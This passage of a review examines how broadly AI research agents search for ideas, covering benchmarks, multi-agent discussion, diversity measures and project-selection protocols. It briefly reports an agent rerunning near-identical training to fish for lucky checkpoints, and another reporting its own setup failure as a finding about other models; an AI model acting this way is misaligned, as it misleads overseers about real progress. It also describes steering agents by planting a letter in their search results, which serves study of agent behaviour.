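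The model's reasoning shows the change within a run more clearly. In AIDE with Qwen3-32B, a second model counted how often the agent considered a different approach, adjusted the current one, or fixed an error. Considering different approaches fell from about 75% of the count early in the run to about 25% at the end, while adjusting the current approach rose from 15% to over 50%. More time may not reverse this, because novelty stayed flat when the researchers extended some AIRA runs to 30 episodes.

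A second measure compares each program with what people had tried. For every competition, Bhushan and colleagues searched between 877 and 3,747 public notebooks for the closest matches, and GPT-5 rated how much the agent's approach differed from them, again from 0 to 4. AIDE with GPT-5 averaged 1.42, and the two Qwen3-32B agents scored 0.84 and 0.80. Notebooks that reached gold-medal level after a competition averaged 0.74 when compared with earlier notebooks. But only 21% of the GPT-5 runs reached medal level.

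An agent can therefore get stuck in a region that no human competitor visited. One run on the cassava leaf competition began with a conventional method and reached the maximum score of 4 on this second measure by its fourth episode. It then refined that approach until the end of the run, and its accuracy was the same in six consecutive episodes. The researchers also examined 92 episodes that ranked in the top fifth for difference from human work and the bottom fifth for results. In 80 of them, the agent kept refining the approach, and the median change in its result was zero.

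### Reused ideas on research tasks

An approach counts as new on this second measure if no one in the Kaggle sample used it, even if it is standard elsewhere in machine learning. The research group Epoch AI evaluates models beyond Kaggle, on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six recent models against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it.

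Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an earlier round of the evaluation, models fell short on open-ended tasks such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra reported the failures as a key finding about the models instead of correcting the setup and trying again. Each model attempted each task only once in that round, so the results can reveal habits that recur across tasks but not how much a model's result on one task would vary between attempts.

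*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a separate Epoch test that gave agents far more room to explore. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new method for improving a trained language model. Their results were compared with the gain from a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved none of that gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% after a correction for its method's slower training, and apparently did so by copying earlier methods.

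When progress stalled, both agents repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the purpose was to fish for better checkpoints (saved versions of the model). A best-score curve would have shown these lucky repeats as progress, and someone comparing separate runs could mistake them for a better approach.

Narrow search was not the only obstacle. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments produced negative results.

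## Checking whether many agents propose the same ideas

In most of the tasks discussed so far, the agents were given a problem and could differ only in how they solved it. Research agents also propose hypotheses and projects, and a laboratory may run hundreds of agents at once. If most of them settle on the same few ideas, the laboratory repeats the same research many times, even if each proposal looks good on its own.

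### Why scoring ideas one at a time misses this

The usual test of a research idea is to compare it with published work. Even a perfect test of this kind looks at one idea at a time, so it can't show that the ideas resemble one another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% report any method for checking novelty, though this figure is approximate because a second reader often classified the systems differently on this point.

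Suppose two groups of four agents each look for ways to stop a neural network from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones, and each agent proposes one idea. A novelty check scores each idea as 1 minus its similarity to the closest published paper. That similarity is 0.4 for every idea, so all eight score 0.6.

The agents in group A all propose rules for choosing which old training examples to show the network again, and any two of their ideas have a similarity of 0.95. In group B, one agent proposes such a rule, another proposes freezing parts of the network, a third proposes adding new parts for each skill, and the last proposes changing the optimizer. Any two of these ideas have a similarity of 0.2.

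| | Novelty of each idea | Similarity of any two ideas | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| Group B | 0.6 | 0.20 | 3.79 |

Group A has proposed little more than one distinct idea, and group B almost four. A filter that rejects ideas with low novelty would pass all eight proposals. It could even make a large pool narrower. If one unexplored region is especially far from published work, the highest-scoring proposals may all come from there.

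### Comparing agents with human researchers

Ideas on the same subject always have something in common, so a concentration score needs a baseline, such as human papers that grew out of the same literature. The researcher gives the agents a few published papers, asks for new ideas, and collects human papers that later cited the same starting papers. The set with the smaller average distance between ideas, measured on samples of equal size, is more concentrated. The distance to the starting papers shows how far each set has moved from them.

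In comparisons like this, agents' ideas tend to be more concentrated than those in the human papers and closer to the starting literature. Agents also tend to apply new methods to existing questions more often than they raise new questions.

Comparing agents' ideas with human papers can exaggerate how much narrower the agents' ideas are. Embeddings reflect wording as well as substance, and agents' ideas often follow one template, while each human team has its own vocabulary. The human set may also include papers that cite a starting paper only in passing and study something unrelated, which makes the set look broader. Having a language model rewrite both sets as short summaries in the same format would remove some of the difference in wording, but it wouldn't remove the unrelated papers.

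How narrow the ideas are also depends on the model. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited scientists to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists submitted 25,139 sets of ratings. Models without step-by-step reasoning converged on similar hypotheses, while reasoning models were as diverse as the human authors. A scientist had already chosen each puzzle, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models would choose equally varied puzzles from a whole field.

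All the models, including the broad ones, proposed null hypotheses (predictions that an effect does not exist) far less often than humans did. Average distance can miss this gap, since a pool of hypotheses may be widely spread and still contain no null hypotheses. Counting the share of each kind of hypothesis would reveal it.

Bao and colleagues also give reasons to be careful about who or what judges the ideas. Language models acting as judges gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high ratings, and strongly favoured hypotheses from language models when rating novelty. Common automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the experts. The scientists themselves preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, so a person who picks from a broad pool may narrow it again.

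Measuring the variety of a set of ideas seems to work better than measuring the novelty of a single idea. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to judge diversity in pairwise comparisons. The Vendi score matched the experts' judgments in 87% of cases, and average pairwise distance matched them in 81%.

### The 936 studies by AI agents

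For twelve weeks in 2026, 936 AI agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system, and wrote 936 studies. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) lists Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors for the preprint about the experiment, and *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes its results in detail. The human operators chose research topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

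Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance, while the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replicating results.

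The gap was much larger in continual learning, which deals with the forgetting problem in the example above and was the agents' largest line of research. The preprint compares 125 of the agents' studies on this subject with 166 papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| Share of papers that | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| introduce a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
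| propose a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves, and stopped there. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that other researchers could use.

The true difference is probably between the two comparisons. The 0.39 points may understate it, because Bao and colleagues found that language-model judges were too generous about the novelty of machine-written hypotheses. The table may overstate it, because conference reviewers, who favour new contributions, had already rejected many other human papers but had not screened the agents' studies.

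Neither comparison measures concentration directly. A study that introduces nothing new can still examine a question no other agent has looked at, and the popularity of continual learning may reflect the topics the operators chose. Torres notes that the full archive of papers, code, reviews and chat logs is public, so other researchers could calculate how similar the 936 studies are.

Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. This is compatible with the finding that models rarely propose null hypotheses, because an agent can predict an effect and then fail to find it. In 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, the agents wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none.

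### How discussion affects a group's ideas

Developers often let agents discuss their ideas, hoping that different viewpoints will produce more variety. Chen and colleagues tested this by having groups of agents discuss a research topic for several rounds, after which an editor turned each discussion into a single proposal. For each setting, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. They then measured how much the proposals varied between discussions to see whether separate groups arrived at the same ideas.

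The roles in the agents' prompts made a large difference to how varied the proposals were. Groups of early-career researchers without a leader had the highest Vendi score, 8.08. Groups of experts had the lowest, 4.65, even though the experts came from different fields. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experts settled on safe generalities that everyone could accept. The experts' proposals scored higher for overall quality, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but the junior groups' were rated the most workable.

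When all the agents talked to one another as equals, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the narrowing to expertise combined with hierarchy, so removing the experts is not necessarily the solution. Because all of these groups held discussions, the scores show that the form of a discussion matters, but they don't measure how much variety the groups would have had without discussion.

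Adding agents to a discussion brought almost no new ideas, but it didn't reduce the number of ideas either. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven. Multiplying each ratio by the group size gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the larger groups were slightly more varied. If the four extra agents had contributed nothing, the ratio would have fallen to 0.44.

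Within each discussion, ideas became more varied from round to round, but the proposals from separate discussions remained much alike. A developer who reads only one group's chat log may therefore see lively disagreement without realizing that 49 other groups had the same argument.

### The interaction tax

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, compared agents that communicate with agents that work independently on 11 optimisation tasks, all with an automatic evaluator. Some teams used copies of a single model, and others mixed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. The teams worked in several ways:

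- In a chain, each agent revises the previous agent's solution.
- In a review loop, one agent solves the task, another criticises the solution, and a third revises it.
- In a debate, agents exchange criticism for two rounds, and a final agent merges their solutions.
- In independent drafting, agents never see one another's solutions, and a final agent merges them.

The table shows how much each way of working changed the score compared with independent generation. On this scale, 0 is a trivial solution and 1 is the best known result. The last two columns show averages recalculated from the published figures for each task, leaving out one of the eight tasks.

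| Way of working | Same model | Mixed models | Same model, without Erdős task | Mixed models, without Erdős task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 | −0.003 | −0.014 |
| Review loop | +0.044 | −0.035 | +0.003 | +0.001 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.007 | −0.109 |
| Independent drafting | +0.012 | +0.016 | +0.003 | +0.009 |

Ann and colleagues conclude that reading complete solutions helps copies of one model refine their work, but makes a mixed team lose the differences that were its main advantage. They call this loss the interaction tax.

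Much of the evidence comes from one mathematical problem, the Erdős overlap task. GPT-4o gave the same trivial solution every time, and it scored better than most of the other two models' solutions. Without this task, the review loop's loss disappears and the chain's loss shrinks. Debate still does much worse with mixed models than with copies of one model, so the case against debate is stronger than the case against communication in general.

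It is also doubtful that lost variety explains the lower scores. According to the main text, the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before the agents interacted to 0.229 afterwards. But the appendix gives 0.229 as the distance after a final agent had merged independent drafts. The average distance was 0.312 both for solutions from debates and for repeated samples from a single model. By this measure, neither mixing the models nor having them debate changed variety much.

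Variety is more likely to disappear in the merging step. On five of seven tasks, the final agent copied the best draft at least 80% of the time instead of combining parts of several drafts.

Criticism helped mixed teams when mistakes were easy to find. In the knapsack task, a solution must stay below a weight limit, and a critic can suggest removing an item. Mixed teams produced valid solutions in ten of ten debates, compared with two of ten for single-model teams. In another task, teams must find a set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced, as 3, 7 and 11 are. Violations are much harder to spot in this task, and mixed teams produced no valid solutions in ten debates, compared with six for single-model teams.

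Ann and colleagues recommend that agents first write their solutions independently and then let an evaluator rank them. They recommend criticism after that only if the task has mistakes that are easy to check. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a milder version of this rule in a research environment called the Station. Each new agent there spends its first 20 time steps without access to other agents or the shared knowledge base, although it can read its own predecessors' notes.

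### When communication helps

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found large benefits from letting identical agents share their work. Their agents follow a protocol that is meant to prevent early agreement:

1. Each agent claims a numbered slot, looks at what the others have claimed, and announces a different approach.
2. It posts its findings to a shared log, with evidence that lets others reproduce them.
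3. It adopts another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and keeps at least one meaningful variation of its own.

The protocol was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules. Teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens. All of the five-agent teams' successes came from four of the 25 games. A single agent had failed at one of these in all 64 attempts, while the teams solved it 65% of the time.

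In another task, four agents had 96 hours to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. They began with four different methods. Then one agent found a compact network that uses the same layer nine times, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it. A diversity measure would have dropped sharply at that point, but the agents went on to improve different parts of the shared design and got the program down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working independently reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

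Keeping a variation also helped late in that run. One agent had a version of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was already down to 1,970, so a greedy search would have discarded it. The agent combined it with a teammate's design for the final layer, which reduced it to 1,959 bytes and led to the final result.

On polyomino packing, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. Both groups had the same total working time. Park and colleagues compared only the highest-scoring runs here because they wanted to know whether communication can lead to a new record. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how a typical team would do.

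The advantage of communication disappeared under some conditions. Independent agents were ahead until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens, since coordination takes effort before it produces anything. When five agents had to share the number of moves normally allowed to one, they did worse than a single agent on both games tested. Communication also gave no advantage over independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better, so they may give up a good approach for a worse one.

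These results don't isolate the effect of communication on variety, because every team was told to choose different approaches. Comparing these teams with teams that share a log but don't get those instructions would show how much the instructions contribute.

That comparison matters because advice on what agents should share conflicts. Ann and colleagues suggest that sharing only scores or short descriptions might preserve independent exploration. But Maier reports that in controlled trials from the 936-agent experiment, showing agents each other's scores made them crowd around an early leader. Park and colleagues' agents also saw scores, but did well with them. A rule about when an agent may copy another could therefore matter more than how much information they exchange.

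Communication can even widen a search. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. According to Park and colleagues' summary, coordinating agents found more flaws than independent ones, but also used more tokens and searched more broadly. In the areas that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The extra flaws apparently came from searching more places rather than from searching any one place more efficiently.

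A developer can test whether communication makes a system's agents propose similar ideas by running the same number of agents with and without it, on equal budgets, and comparing the Vendi scores of their proposals at regular intervals. It also helps to save each agent's first proposal before the agent reads any messages. If those proposals are already alike, stopping communication won't make them more varied.

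### Agents that choose the same project

Agents that never communicate can still choose the same projects, because copies of a model tend to agree on which project looks best. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment by Averroes Labs in which 120 agents each chose a project in AI safety. Their choices overlapped about as much as if only 60 equally popular projects had existed. Choosing projects by a weighted random draw raised that number to about 890.

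These numbers measure how often agents choose the same project, so the second can exceed the number of agents. If 120 agents picked at random from 60 equally popular projects, they would cover about 52 of them, and about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs of agents would share a project. With 890 projects, they would cover about 112, and about eight pairs would share one. An estimate based on so few matches is imprecise, but the difference between 60 and 890 is far too large to be due to chance.

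The protocol for the draw has five steps:

1. Divide the field into five to ten options, and list two or three example projects for each.
2. Give each option a weight according to how much promising work it contains. Do not lower the weight of an option because it seems crowded.
3. Draw one option with a real random number generator, since language models are bad at choosing randomly by themselves.
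4. Divide the chosen option into narrower ones and repeat, until the draw produces a single question that a first experiment could test.
5. Work on that project.

The agents spread so widely because they repeat the draw. Suppose all agents list the same three options, with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The chance that two agents draw the same option is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 0.35. After three rounds with similar weights, the chance that they have matched every time is about 0.04, the same as if each had drawn once from 24 equally likely projects. Agents spread out even more when their lists are longer or differ from each other. If every agent instead took its favourite from the same list, they would all end up on one project. In the experiment, agents that listed options and then picked a favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents without any help.

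The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project that it considers second-best, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much value this loses. Whether the draw helps overall depends partly on how close the projects are in value. For example, two agents might choose between a project worth 10 and a project worth 8, where doing the same project twice adds nothing. If both take the better one, the total is 10. If each tosses a coin, they choose different projects half the time, for a total of 18, and the average over all outcomes is 13.5. If the second project is worth only 3, the average falls to 9.75, which is less than the 10 they would get if both took the better project. A second attempt at the same project can also be useful, for instance as a check on the first result, in which case crowding is less wasteful than this example assumes.

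Assigning the projects centrally would give 18 every time, so a random draw makes the most sense when nobody can coordinate the agents. For large groups of agents, *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes a system between central assignment and a random draw. Humans would publish calls for research, and agents would compete for grants and review one another's work, as human scientists do. The paper argues that agents in a shared environment without such institutions duplicate effort and tend to herd.

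Agents from different organisations have no common planner, so Averroes Labs tried to reach them with a public letter that recommends the draw. The team tested about 50 versions by inserting links to the letter into the search results of roughly 5,300 agents running on six Claude and GPT models. Small changes to the letter had large effects. When the title gave an instruction, 4 of 20 GPT-6 Astra agents followed the protocol, compared with 15 of 16 when it matched the question they were searching for. Asking agents to pass the letter on roughly halved the share of Claude Opus agents that followed it, from 56 of 105 to 29 of 105.

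Uptake was much lower when agents were not looking for this kind of advice. Of 16 OpenAI agents told to look for advice for AI agents, 10 followed the protocol, but none of the 16 that looked for general research advice did. Among agents doing a literature review, none of 221 OpenAI agents opened the letter, and 18 of 70 Opus agents followed the protocol. Uptake on the open web may be even lower, because the team had inserted the link into the search results. Developers who run their own agents don't need the letter, because they can put the five steps in the prompt.

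## Deciding whether a broader search would do better

A narrow search does not always make an agent's results worse, and researchers disagree about whether a broader one improves them. In an experiment on Kaggle competitions, agents did worse when their first ideas were alike, but in FML-bench, the number of solution families in a run had almost no relation to the run's result.

### Varied first ideas on Kaggle competitions

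In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 agent runs on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The runs combined six language models with two agent designs. The researchers looked only at the first drafts in each run, at most five, and noted what type of model the agent planned to train, such as decision trees or a convolutional network. They measured diversity as the Shannon entropy of these types. With logarithms to base 2, five drafts of one type have an entropy of 0, a 3-1-1 split has 1.37, and five different types have 2.32.

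Agents with higher entropy won medals more often, but this is weak evidence that variety helps. The agents form two clusters by language model. Agents with stronger models planned an average of 3.5 different types in their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for those with weaker models. A stronger model may know more types and also write better code, so its agents would win more medals even if variety made no difference.

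The researchers therefore ran an experiment with DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs each. AIRA's normal prompt encourages variety by showing the model its earlier drafts, asking for different ideas, and asking for one simple draft, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. For the low-variety prompt, the researchers removed both requests and told the model to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. The share of competitions in which the agents used at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points for greedy AIRA and by 8.4 points for AIRA with Monte Carlo tree search.

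About half of this drop came from two competitions on text normalisation, which means turning written text such as "3 kg" into the words a person would say. This implies that the medal rate fell by roughly 40 points in those two competitions and by an average of only 4 or 5 points in the other 20. In the text normalisation competitions, the low-variety agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. So variety helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they could not implement an idea, and an agent that writes better code needs those alternatives less.

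The low-variety prompt also dropped the request for advanced drafts, so simpler solutions may explain some of the loss. More importantly, the researchers compared the normal level of variety only with a lower one, yet they conclude that increasing variety improves performance. Raising it above normal could help, do nothing or do harm.

They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's choice of words is, and the medal rate stayed about the same. More random wording does not necessarily lead an agent to try a different type of model, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of more varied ideas.

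### Weak correlations in FML-bench

Zou and colleagues gave six agents the same language model, GPT-5.4, and 100 steps per run. Each agent worked on each of 18 tasks three times, which makes 324 runs. Every task starts from working research code, and the score is the improvement as a share of the metric's possible range. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% counts as 0.10, and a result below the baseline counts as 0. (On three tasks with no worst possible value, the score is the share of the baseline's error that the agent removed.)

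The AI Scientist-v2, a tree search, had the highest average, 0.193, with greedy autoresearch just behind at 0.192. AIDE averaged 0.178 and OpenEvolve 0.151. AIRA and the first version of The AI Scientist, which tests a list of separate ideas one after another, both averaged 0.132.

The table shows the rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, between each of four measures of breadth and the improvement. The last two columns split the tasks by how readily agents found gains, using a measure explained below.

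| Measure | All 18 tasks | Nine "dense" tasks | Nine "sparse" tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution clusters per valid candidate | +0.012 | −0.050 | +0.026 |
| Spread | +0.094 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| Reach | +0.115 | +0.043 | +0.026 |
| Effective dimension | −0.140 | −0.122 | −0.065 |

Across all tasks, runs that moved farther from the starting code (reach) did slightly better, and runs that scattered in more directions (effective dimension) did slightly worse. Based on the squared correlations, reach accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks and effective dimension for about 2%. Zou and colleagues tested 12 measures, and neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

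Pooling the tasks also distorts the correlations. Typical improvements range from about 0.01 on an image-recognition task to about 0.9 on a task in which a language model has to forget information, so a run's rank among the 324 depends heavily on its task. Agents also moved farther from the starting code on the dense tasks (average reach 102) than on the sparse ones (85). Such differences between tasks can produce a positive correlation between reach and improvement even if going farther makes no difference within any task. Within each half of the tasks, the correlation for reach is close to zero.

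The same weakness affects the result for solution clusters. Large differences between tasks could hide a benefit of variety within each task. A fairer analysis would rank the 18 runs on each task separately and then average the correlations.

FML-bench may also contain too few broad searches to show how breadth affects results. One annotator classified 1,620 sampled edits, and most of each agent's edits changed part of the training recipe, such as the loss function, the optimizer or the learning schedule. The correlation could also arise because agents that make no progress try more different things.

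Zou and colleagues reported the opposite in an earlier paper on the benchmark, from October 2025. Greater spread went with better results on five of eight tasks, although not all the correlations were significant. They compared runs within each task, which avoids the pooling problem, but each correlation rests on only about 15 runs. The narrowest agent, Claude Code, also stopped after an average of 7% of its steps. An agent that runs seven experiments will usually show less variety and get worse results than one that runs 100.

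### How far the two findings fit together

Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the variety of an agent's first plans, while Zou and colleagues measured the variety of its code over a whole run. Suppose an agent drafts five types of model, picks the best and refines it for 95 steps. Its diversity is the highest possible on the first measure, but on the second, most of its programs may fall into one or two clusters.

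The tasks also differ. In a Kaggle competition, the agent starts without a solution, so its choice of model type matters a great deal. In FML-bench, the agent starts with code that already settles much of that choice. In one task, for example, the image features are fixed, and the agent improves only the classifier that uses them.

Both findings could therefore be correct. An agent may benefit from a few different starting ideas and gain little from more variety later on. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would need to change the number of distinct first ideas on the FML-bench tasks while keeping the rest of the agent the same. For now, the Kaggle experiment is good evidence against starting with five versions of one idea, because the researchers changed the variety themselves, but it gives no reason to keep a search broad throughout.

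### Many helpful changes or few

Zou and colleagues propose that the best search strategy depends on how many changes raise the score. If many small changes do, greedy search can add them one by one. If few do, greedy search rejects nearly everything it tries, while an agent that keeps several candidates can continue developing one that scores poorly at first.

To check this, they divided the tasks into nine dense and nine sparse ones after the runs. The next table shows the average improvements, recalculated from the published results for each task. The last column leaves out ColoredMNIST, a task in which the colours of handwritten digits mislead the model. AdaptiveSearch is an agent that Zou and colleagues built to test their rule.

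| Agent | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks | Sparse tasks without ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch (greedy) | 0.349 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 0.318 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
| AIDE | 0.300 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.239 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 0.231 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| AIRA | 0.219 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.345 | 0.071 | not published |

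The averages fit the rule, with greedy search ranking first on the dense tasks and sixth of seven on the sparse ones. But about 60% of the tree search's lead over greedy search on the sparse tasks comes from ColoredMNIST, where the tree search's results varied widely between rounds. Counting the tasks on which each search did better shows the same pattern, but more weakly. The tree search did better on six of the nine sparse tasks, and greedy search did better on six of the nine dense ones, with one tie.

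The measure used to make the split also fits the rule poorly. It adds up the improvements of all candidates that beat the starting program, then divides by the sum of their distances from it, each as a share of the run's longest distance. Suppose 50 candidates in one run each improve the score by 0.02, and five candidates in another run each improve it by 0.5, all at half the longest distance. The first run has a density of 0.04 and the second has a density of 1.0, although ten times as many candidates helped in the first. The split therefore depends more on the size of the gains than on the number of helpful changes.

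A developer can't use this measure to choose a strategy in advance, because it requires finished runs. A more direct test is to ask the model for 20 or 30 separate edits to the starting program and count how many raise the score by more than the evaluator's noise. If ten do, greedy search is a sensible start, but if one or none does, the agent will probably need to keep weaker candidates in the search or make larger changes.

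### AdaptiveSearch

AdaptiveSearch begins as a greedy search and broadens when progress stalls. After 51 steps, it starts checking how much the best validation score has risen over the last 50 steps. If the gain is 0.025 or less on the benchmark's scale, the agent switches permanently to a broader search. If more than 30 steps remain, it opens three branches from the best three programs so far and works on them in turn. Each branch must begin with a different mechanism, not just different settings. Within each branch, the search is greedy again.

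On some tasks, this amounts to a fixed schedule. In the task on recognising objects across photos, drawings and product images, no agent improved the test score by more than 0.014 on average, so an agent would almost always switch after 51 steps, even while still making steady progress.

AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the tree search and 0.192 for greedy search, but this margin is too small to be convincing. Zou and colleagues list how much the other agents' results on each task varied between rounds. For AdaptiveSearch, they show this variation only as error bars in a chart of its averages on the dense and the sparse tasks. The listed figures imply a standard error of about 0.013 for the tree search's average and 0.010 for greedy search's. If AdaptiveSearch's is similar, the standard error of the difference is between 0.015 and 0.018, about as large as the difference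 itself.

A single task can account for the whole margin of 0.015, because a change of 0.27 on one task moves the average of 18 tasks by that much. The tree search's score on one continual-learning task had a standard deviation of 0.339 between rounds. The researchers would need about 15 rounds per agent, instead of three, for a gap of 0.015 to be twice its standard error.

The test also used the same 18 tasks whose results had suggested the rule. To decide when a branch has stayed too close to the starting code, AdaptiveSearch uses the longest reach that any agent achieved on that task in the earlier 324 runs. A developer with a new task would not have that figure. And because the agent changes several things at once after the switch, we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped: the branches, the demand for new mechanisms or the extra guidance. A useful control would continue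 a single greedy search and only ask it for a new mechanism after the stall.

Repeating greedy search produces a larger gain but takes more computation. The best of three autoresearch runs averaged 0.239 across the tasks, compared with 0.192 for a single run, but three runs take 300 steps instead of 100. The 0.239 is also somewhat inflated because the best run is chosen by its test score. Still, anyone with enough computation should compare an elaborate broad search with a few fresh runs of a simple one.

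### Comparisons with simple sampling

The simplest alternative to a search is to ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best. On several kinds of task, Gideoni and colleagues tested this method and their batch method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs. The table shows how often each method matched or beat a purpose-built agent on the same budget.

| Tasks | Purpose-built agent | Independent programs | Batches with examples |
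|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematics problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten Kaggle competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ten programming-contest problems | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Neither simple method favors high-scoring parents or keeps an archive to maintain variety. Their results suggest that these features add little on many tasks. They don't show that variety is useless, because independent programs can be quite varied. Kaggle is the exception for fully independent sampling, probably because a machine-learning program benefits from repeated corrections. The evidence is also limited, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematics problem and could write only 50 programs per contest problem, which gives evolution little chance to improve them.

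Hints in the prompt can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle task includes advice to vary the sizes of the circles, place some at corners and edges, and use a numerical optimizer. The agent reached its published best result in three of three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little beyond the problem itself. A comparison between a broad and a narrow agent is therefore meaningful only if both get the same hints.

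In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) made a similar comparison on a biology problem, writing a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA to which proteins bind. Smith compared ten versions of a research loop, each run ten times, against the expected best of 15 independent programs, and seven versions did not beat it. The most elaborate loop, which made the model write hypotheses, predictions and reviews of its mistakes, averaged 0.794 after 15 scored attempts, compared with about 0.846 for the independent programs, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. A minimal loop that gave the model only the task, the scoring rules, the starting program and its last attempt averaged 0.890.

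The minimal loop's advantage disappeared on DNA data that the agents had not used. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the elaborate loop's best and 0.876 for the best independent program. In one run, the score on the new data fell from 0.844 to 0.699 while the score on the agent's own test kept rising. The study covers one task and one model, GLM-4.7, but it gives a good reason to judge both broad and narrow searches on data not used in the search.

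When Smith's elaborate loop went several attempts without improvement, it also started a second agent without the history of past experiments and gave it an assumption to question and an inspiration from another discipline. Smith reports that this worked no better than a simple control instruction. So broadening a search after a stall doesn't always help, and the quality of the new ideas may matter more than the timing.

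### Better operators before a better search policy

A search policy is the rule for choosing which candidate to work on next. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that, in AIRA's results, tree search and evolutionary search brought only marginal benefits when used with AIDE's operators. This agrees with the test in which changing the exploration constant hardly affected the medal rate.

The policy did matter when combined with other operators. With the best pairing of policy and operators, Toledo and colleagues raised the medal rate on MLE-bench's smaller set of competitions from 39.6% to 47.7%. This 8.1-point gain is about as large as the loss Audran-Reiss and colleagues caused by making AIRA's first ideas alike. Both results suggest that the prompts that generate ideas are a good place to start broadening the search.

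AIRA's joint last place in FML-bench doesn't contradict this. Zou and colleagues gave every agent the same code editor and removed several other components to make the comparison fair. They acknowledge that this may understate how well the agents do in their original form.

### Open problems in mathematics

AI's recent record in mathematics supports current methods, though it may not settle the question. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. Systems that solve such problems can do more than make routine refinements.

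The count is much weaker evidence about breadth, because it covers only successes, not the searches that led to them. A proof may come from a single line of reasoning or from thousands of different attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes earlier AI results of this kind as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions, and adds that several questions remain.

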